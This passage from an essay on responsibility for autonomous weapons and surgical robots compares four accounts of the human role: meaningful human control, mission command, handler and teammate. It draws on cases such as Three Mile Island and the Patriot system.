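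One reply is that a person can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular error. Suppose tests show that a drone misidentifies one target in 50, and a commander sends it against 100 targets. The commander can't know which identifications will be wrong but should expect about two. If civilians are nearby, it is fair to hold the commander responsible for sending the drone anyway. This argument works only if the tests resemble the mission. If the drone fails in conditions that nobody thought to test, responsibility depends on whether somebody should have tested them.

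Another reply separates blame from compensation. A manufacturer can pay for a defect, or a state for an unlawful attack, without proof that any individual was at fault. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) makes a related distinction between deserving blame, having to explain a decision, answering to the public, and taking care to prevent harm. Compensation doesn't settle these forms of responsibility. For example, relatives of the people on Flight 655 received money, but no one was tried.

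These replies considerably weaken the claim that nobody can be responsible, but they do not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. In both the surgical and the military case, people and institutions made decisions they could reasonably be asked to defend, although secrecy, immunity or missing records can keep others from examining those decisions. Complete records from the machine would often help more with this problem than a new theory of blame would.

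Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light went out when the control system signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but operators took the dark light to mean that it was shut. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the panel's indicator was misleading.

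The Patriot director whom the army's board wanted to reprimand was in a similar position because, according to Hawley, the director's order to prepare also launched a missile. Elish's account does not excuse every operator. Investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain by the information he had and still faulted him. Investigators have to establish what the person could see, what they could change and how long they had. These facts are also a fair test of any rule that puts a human in charge.

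### What is the human supposed to do?

Four competing descriptions of the human role answer these questions differently.

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term *meaningful human control* to the weapons debate in 2013. In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three requirements: the operator must make an informed and conscious decision about using the weapon, have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have trained with a properly designed and tested weapon. In a later philosophical version by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, the machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both its abilities and their own responsibility for it. All these conditions are meant to ensure that the person nominally in charge actually has control.

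*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is too narrow a concept for robots that act largely by themselves, because it assumes low autonomy and an operator who manages every detail. The paper proposes mission command instead. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, sets roles and constraints, and monitors progress, but lets subordinates work out how to achieve the result. This suits an uncrewed jet with an unreliable link better than constant direction would.

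Their criticism applies more to the word "control" than to Horowitz and Scharre's requirements, which do not demand that anyone steer the weapon. The UN experts have already adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. Mission command also depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and a subordinate who recognises when the order no longer serves its purpose. A lieutenant who finds a school beside the target can work out that the commander would not want the attack, whereas software might attack anyway while staying within every programmed constraint. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Because a lieutenant can be court-martialled, a commander who delegates to one also passes on some responsibility that would stay with the commander if the task went to a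 robot.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Nathan Wood (2026) proposes that surgeons and soldiers treat AI whose workings they can't inspect the way a handler treats a working dog. A handler knows what the dog can do, learns its habits, directs it and answers for what happens. Calling surgeons and soldiers handlers instead of users makes clear that they need training with the particular system, and that its unpredictability does not remove their responsibility.

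The comparison also shows why a single measure of trust is not enough. Wood follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in separating trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral qualities. One weapon may reliably find and hit enemy vehicles, but its targeting may not factor in civilians beside them. Another may strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A peacekeeping force and an army fighting a tank battle could reasonably disagree about which to trust.

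Wood accepts that machines differ from animals. Unlike a dog, a robot can change overnight, because an update can alter how it behaves in situations its handler thought they understood. A pilot may also direct several jets, perhaps with different software, whereas a handler usually works with one dog. The idea therefore fits a surgeon who uses the same robot every week better than an operator who receives five unfamiliar drones.

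#### Are robots teammates?

Supporters of the fourth description treat the robot as a teammate because they expect people to coordinate better with a machine that is predictable and easy to direct. Hepworth and colleagues describe military machines as moving from tools towards teammates as they become more capable and soldiers get used to them. Wood also wants people to eventually see these systems as collaborators.

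The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people instead of building powerful tools that people control. The word may also lead users to expect understanding that the machine does not have. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack qualities that human teams depend on, and that designers should use the ways robots differ from people. Unlike a human teammate, a robot cannot share the blame for a failure and has no reason to avoid it.

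The dispute is partly about two uses of one word. "Teammate" is a helpful description when an engineer is deciding what a robot should tell its operator. It is misleading in an accident report, where it can make the robot sound like another person who should have been more careful. The four descriptions also place different demands on the human:

| Human role | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | What the person needs time for |
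|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The situation, the likely effects and the system's limits | Make a real choice and prevent or stop the action where possible | Considering the decision before it takes effect |
| Meaningful human command | The mission, its risks and how the robot will apply the order | State intent and constraints, and withdraw the task | Briefing beforehand and checking progress |
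| Humans as handlers | The habits and weaknesses of this particular system | Direct it, restrain it and refuse to use it | Regular practice, repeated after changes |
| Robots as teammates | The robot's current aim and when it needs help | Coordinate, redirect it and repair misunderstandings | Exchanging information throughout the task |

A surgeon who approves a single cut on a duct that is not moving can meet the requirement in the first row if the display is clear and the approval expires quickly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could hardly have met it by pressing a button in the minute they had. Other people had already made most of the meaningful decisions when they wrote the computer's criteria and equipped the battery.
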